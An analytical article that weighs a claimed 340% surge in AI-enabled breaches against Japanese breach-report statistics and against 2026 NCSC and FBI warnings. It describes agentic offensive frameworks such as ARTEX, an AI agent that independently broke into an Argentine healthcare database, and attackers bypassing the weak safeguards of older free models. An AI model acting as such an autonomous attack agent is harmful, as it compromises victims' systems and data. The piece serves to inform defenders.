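Many countries require organisations to report leaks of personal data to a regulator. Counts of these reports avoid several weaknesses of surveys and security firms' caseloads, and they show that rises larger than 340% do happen. In October 2026 Japan's privacy regulator was receiving reports of hacked personal data at about nine times the spring rate. But this increase came half a year after the Khaleej Times article, and British and American agencies that described similar attacks pointed to cheap AI models and new hacking tools. Japan's figures for the six months covered by the claim are too coarse to confirm or rule out a 340% rise, though they fit poorly with a lasting jump of that size at the start of the war.

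### What a legal duty adds to a count

Failed logins and blocked scans don't have to be reported, so automated traffic doesn't inflate these counts as it does the Gulf governments' totals. The law also defines a reportable breach the same way for everyone, and the regulator knows when each report arrived. Companies must report breaches even if they would rather stay silent. In Japan they must do so within three to five days of discovering a breach, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), a staff article on the website Nippon.com.

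The deadline runs from discovery, however, and IBM's survey found that companies took 183 days on average to discover a breach. A regulator's figures for March therefore include many break-ins from the previous year. Changes in the law can also affect the count. If a legislature lowered the reporting threshold from 500 victims to 100, reports would rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Japan's regulator is working towards amendments to the country's privacy law, according to MLex's *Japan privacy regulator highlights law review, fewer breach notifications* (2026), so its future figures may not be comparable with today's.

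Breach counts usually don't show whether attackers used AI, which is the biggest limitation in judging the 340% figure. Japan's published table has no column for AI use, and many victims wouldn't know anyway.

### Japan's figures for the six months of the claim

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 19,417 breach reports of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, down from 21,007 the year before, according to *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*, a story from the news agency Jiji Press. That fiscal year ended on 31 March 2026, the day the 340% article appeared, and its second half covers the same six months as the reported surge.

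That fall of 7.6% is very weak evidence against a surge. *Double Trouble* counts only 1,256 reports of unauthorised access that year, and most of the rest were probably accidents such as misdirected letters. Hacking could have more than quadrupled between the two halves of the year while the total fell.

The 1,256 reports work out to about 105 a month. From April to June 2026 the commission received 171 a month, or 64% more. This comparison doesn't test the newspaper's claim directly, because the yearly average combines the six months of the reported surge with the six months before it. If the second half of the year had 4.4 times as many reports as the first, the halves would have had about 1,023 and 233 respectively. The second half would have averaged about 171 a month, the same as the following spring.

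So the Japanese figures are compatible with a 340% rise if it came all at once in October 2025 and then stopped. They are equally compatible with steady growth from about 45 reports in April 2025 to about 165 in March 2026, which would have given the second half of that year only 90% more reports than the first.

A jump at the start of the war fits less well. If reports had held steady for 11 months and then risen 340% in March, there would have been about 82 in each of the earlier months and 359 in March. Reports would then have fallen by more than half in April, to 166. The ceasefire of 8 April might explain some of that drop, but companies would have kept discovering March's break-ins for months.

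These figures also cover hacking of every kind. If a sixth of the breaches were AI-enabled at first, and only those rose by 340%, the total would rise by 57%, close to the 64% in Japan. But AI-enabled breaches would then make up nearly half of the new total, almost twice the share that IBM found worldwide, and there is no evidence that Japan was so unusual.

The commission also issues quarterly reports, and the e-Gov Data Portal (2026), the Japanese government's data site, lists the one for January to March 2026. Its count could narrow the possibilities, but the quarter combines two months of peace with one of war, and Japan was far from the fighting. A worldwide test would need monthly counts from American, British and European regulators too.

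### The surge in October

In late October the Personal Information Protection Commission released monthly figures for the first time, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"). The daily averages below are its totals divided by the number of days.

| Period in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
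| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

At that pace, October would have had about 1,600 reports, more than nine times the monthly average for April to June. The daily rate rose by about 410% between September and the first half of October.

On one day in late October, the insurer Sony Life, the retailer Don Quijote, the video game publisher Bandai Namco and Kyushu University all said personal data might have leaked, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Two days later, the government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, promised emergency measures. The 260 million in the headline is about twice Japan's population because it counts people again each time their data leaks.

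Some of the October rise may come from several organisations reporting the same attack. The commission notes that a company and the contractor holding its data may both report the same event. One attack on a cloud provider can also lead to reports from many of its customers, and *Double Trouble* describes such cases as increasingly common. In December, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reported more breaches of this sort.

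But duplicates probably can't explain the whole increase. Even if every attack in October produced five reports and every attack in April produced only one, the 830 reports would represent 166 attacks, the same number as in April, but in about half the time.

Official warnings may also have added to the count by prompting companies to check their systems and find older intrusions. On 7 October, the Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) warned businesses about large leaks, and two days later the government's National Cybersecurity Office issued its own notice, as ScanNetSecurity (2026) reported. The figures are also provisional, and the law covers suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones. For 197 of the 830 reports, the number of people affected was still unknown.

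### Who blamed AI for the Japanese breaches

The claim that AI was behind the surge comes mainly from the press. *Double Trouble* reports that attackers are thought to have used AI in many of the breaches, because AI tools are good at probing systems for weaknesses. It doesn't name anyone who holds this view or give the number of cases.

News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* instead attributes the rise to the loss of a language barrier that once made Japanese companies hard for foreign hackers to attack. This makes sense for phishing emails, which have to sound natural. It is less convincing for attacks on websites and cloud services, where an attacker can often exploit a software flaw without writing any Japanese. Chatbots could also write good Japanese long before October 2026, so the language barrier can't easily explain why reports rose fivefold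 in a few weeks.

A second article from the same outlet, *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*, mentions concern over the "possible use" of Chinese-developed AI. None of this is forensic evidence. AI probably contributed, but the best reason to think so is that British and American agencies, which had investigated incidents themselves, described a wave of automated attacks in the same months.

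### The British warning of 24 November

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said in its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The effects on victims ranged from outages to attackers taking over systems, according to Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

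The NCSC blamed what it calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs connect a language model to hacking tools and use the model to choose each next step. Developers built them for red teaming, in which a company pays hackers to test its defences. An attacker points the program at a target, and it rapidly tries to break into each system the target has connected to the internet. When one method fails, it tries another.

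At a conference in November, Eric Loui of CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it where or how to look. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it run its own commands on a database through a website. Loui said many attackers were using older, freely available models, whose safeguards are easy to get around.

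The NCSC emphasised that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers kept costs down by using free models or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. The frameworks are also noisy, which helps defenders spot them, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

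Neither journalist gives a figure for the rise, so it can't be compared with 340%. Earlier statements suggest that it was recent. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June, but that attacks had not yet risen to match. On 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

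Three weeks later, the agency dated a marked rise in attacks to September. Both statements can be true, because attacks could have risen noticeably and still been far fewer than the newly discovered flaws. Victims may also have taken several weeks to report attacks.

### The American warning of 5 December

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes attacks worldwide on critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. The FBI dated the campaigns it had seen to "at least October 2026". Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that the FBI uses "super intelligence" where others say AI because of an executive order from President Trump. The term doesn't mean the attackers had a more advanced kind of AI.

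Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, the framework that the NCSC also said was attracting the most attention. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a short digest of reporting by The Hacker News, ARTEX came out in July 2026, and the FBI said in an earlier alert that it had been misused since at least August. GitHub no longer hosted it after 8 October, but copies kept spreading. A search of internet scanning data found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels by late November, 90% of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers.

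ARTEX sometimes leaves better evidence of AI use than investigators had in earlier cases. Its name can appear in files or in the label a program sends to a website to identify itself. The FBI also lists less specific signs, such as very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found passwords. Attackers can change the labels, and conventional software can be fast too, but an investigator who finds several of these signs together has good grounds for suspecting an AI agent.

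The FBI did not publish how many incidents there were or name any victims. Skinner reported that in the same week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These statements are good evidence that such attacks were happening on a worrying scale, but they can't show how fast the number was growing.

### Whether the war played a part

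Johnson and Martin don't mention the war with Iran in their articles on the November warning. The FBI's description of the attackers' methods doesn't name Iran or any other country, and Skinner noted that the bureau had not identified them. The Nippon.com and Xinhua articles about Japan don't mention the war either.

Iran may still have been involved. Martin reported that the FBI had seen both criminals and state-sponsored groups using ARTEX, and American officials already suspected Iran of the summer's attacks on water systems. But Japan was not a party to the war, and its surge began months after the heaviest fighting. New tools that anyone could download explain the timing and spread much better than the war does.

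A burst of break-ins in March would be very unlikely to produce a fivefold jump in reports between September and the first half of October. Some of the autumn's reports may concern wartime intrusions, since companies often take months to discover a breach. But those delays vary from hours to years, which would spread reports of the March break-ins over many months.

The autumn surge doesn't make the newspaper's figure right. ARTEX came out more than three months after the article, so it can't have caused the breaches the newspaper described. Attackers had cheap models and other hacking tools by March, and a sharp rise somewhere was possible. But when breaches multiplied in Japan, the regulator published monthly totals within weeks, and well-known companies confirmed that they might have lost data. Nobody appears to have published comparable records for the surge reported in March.
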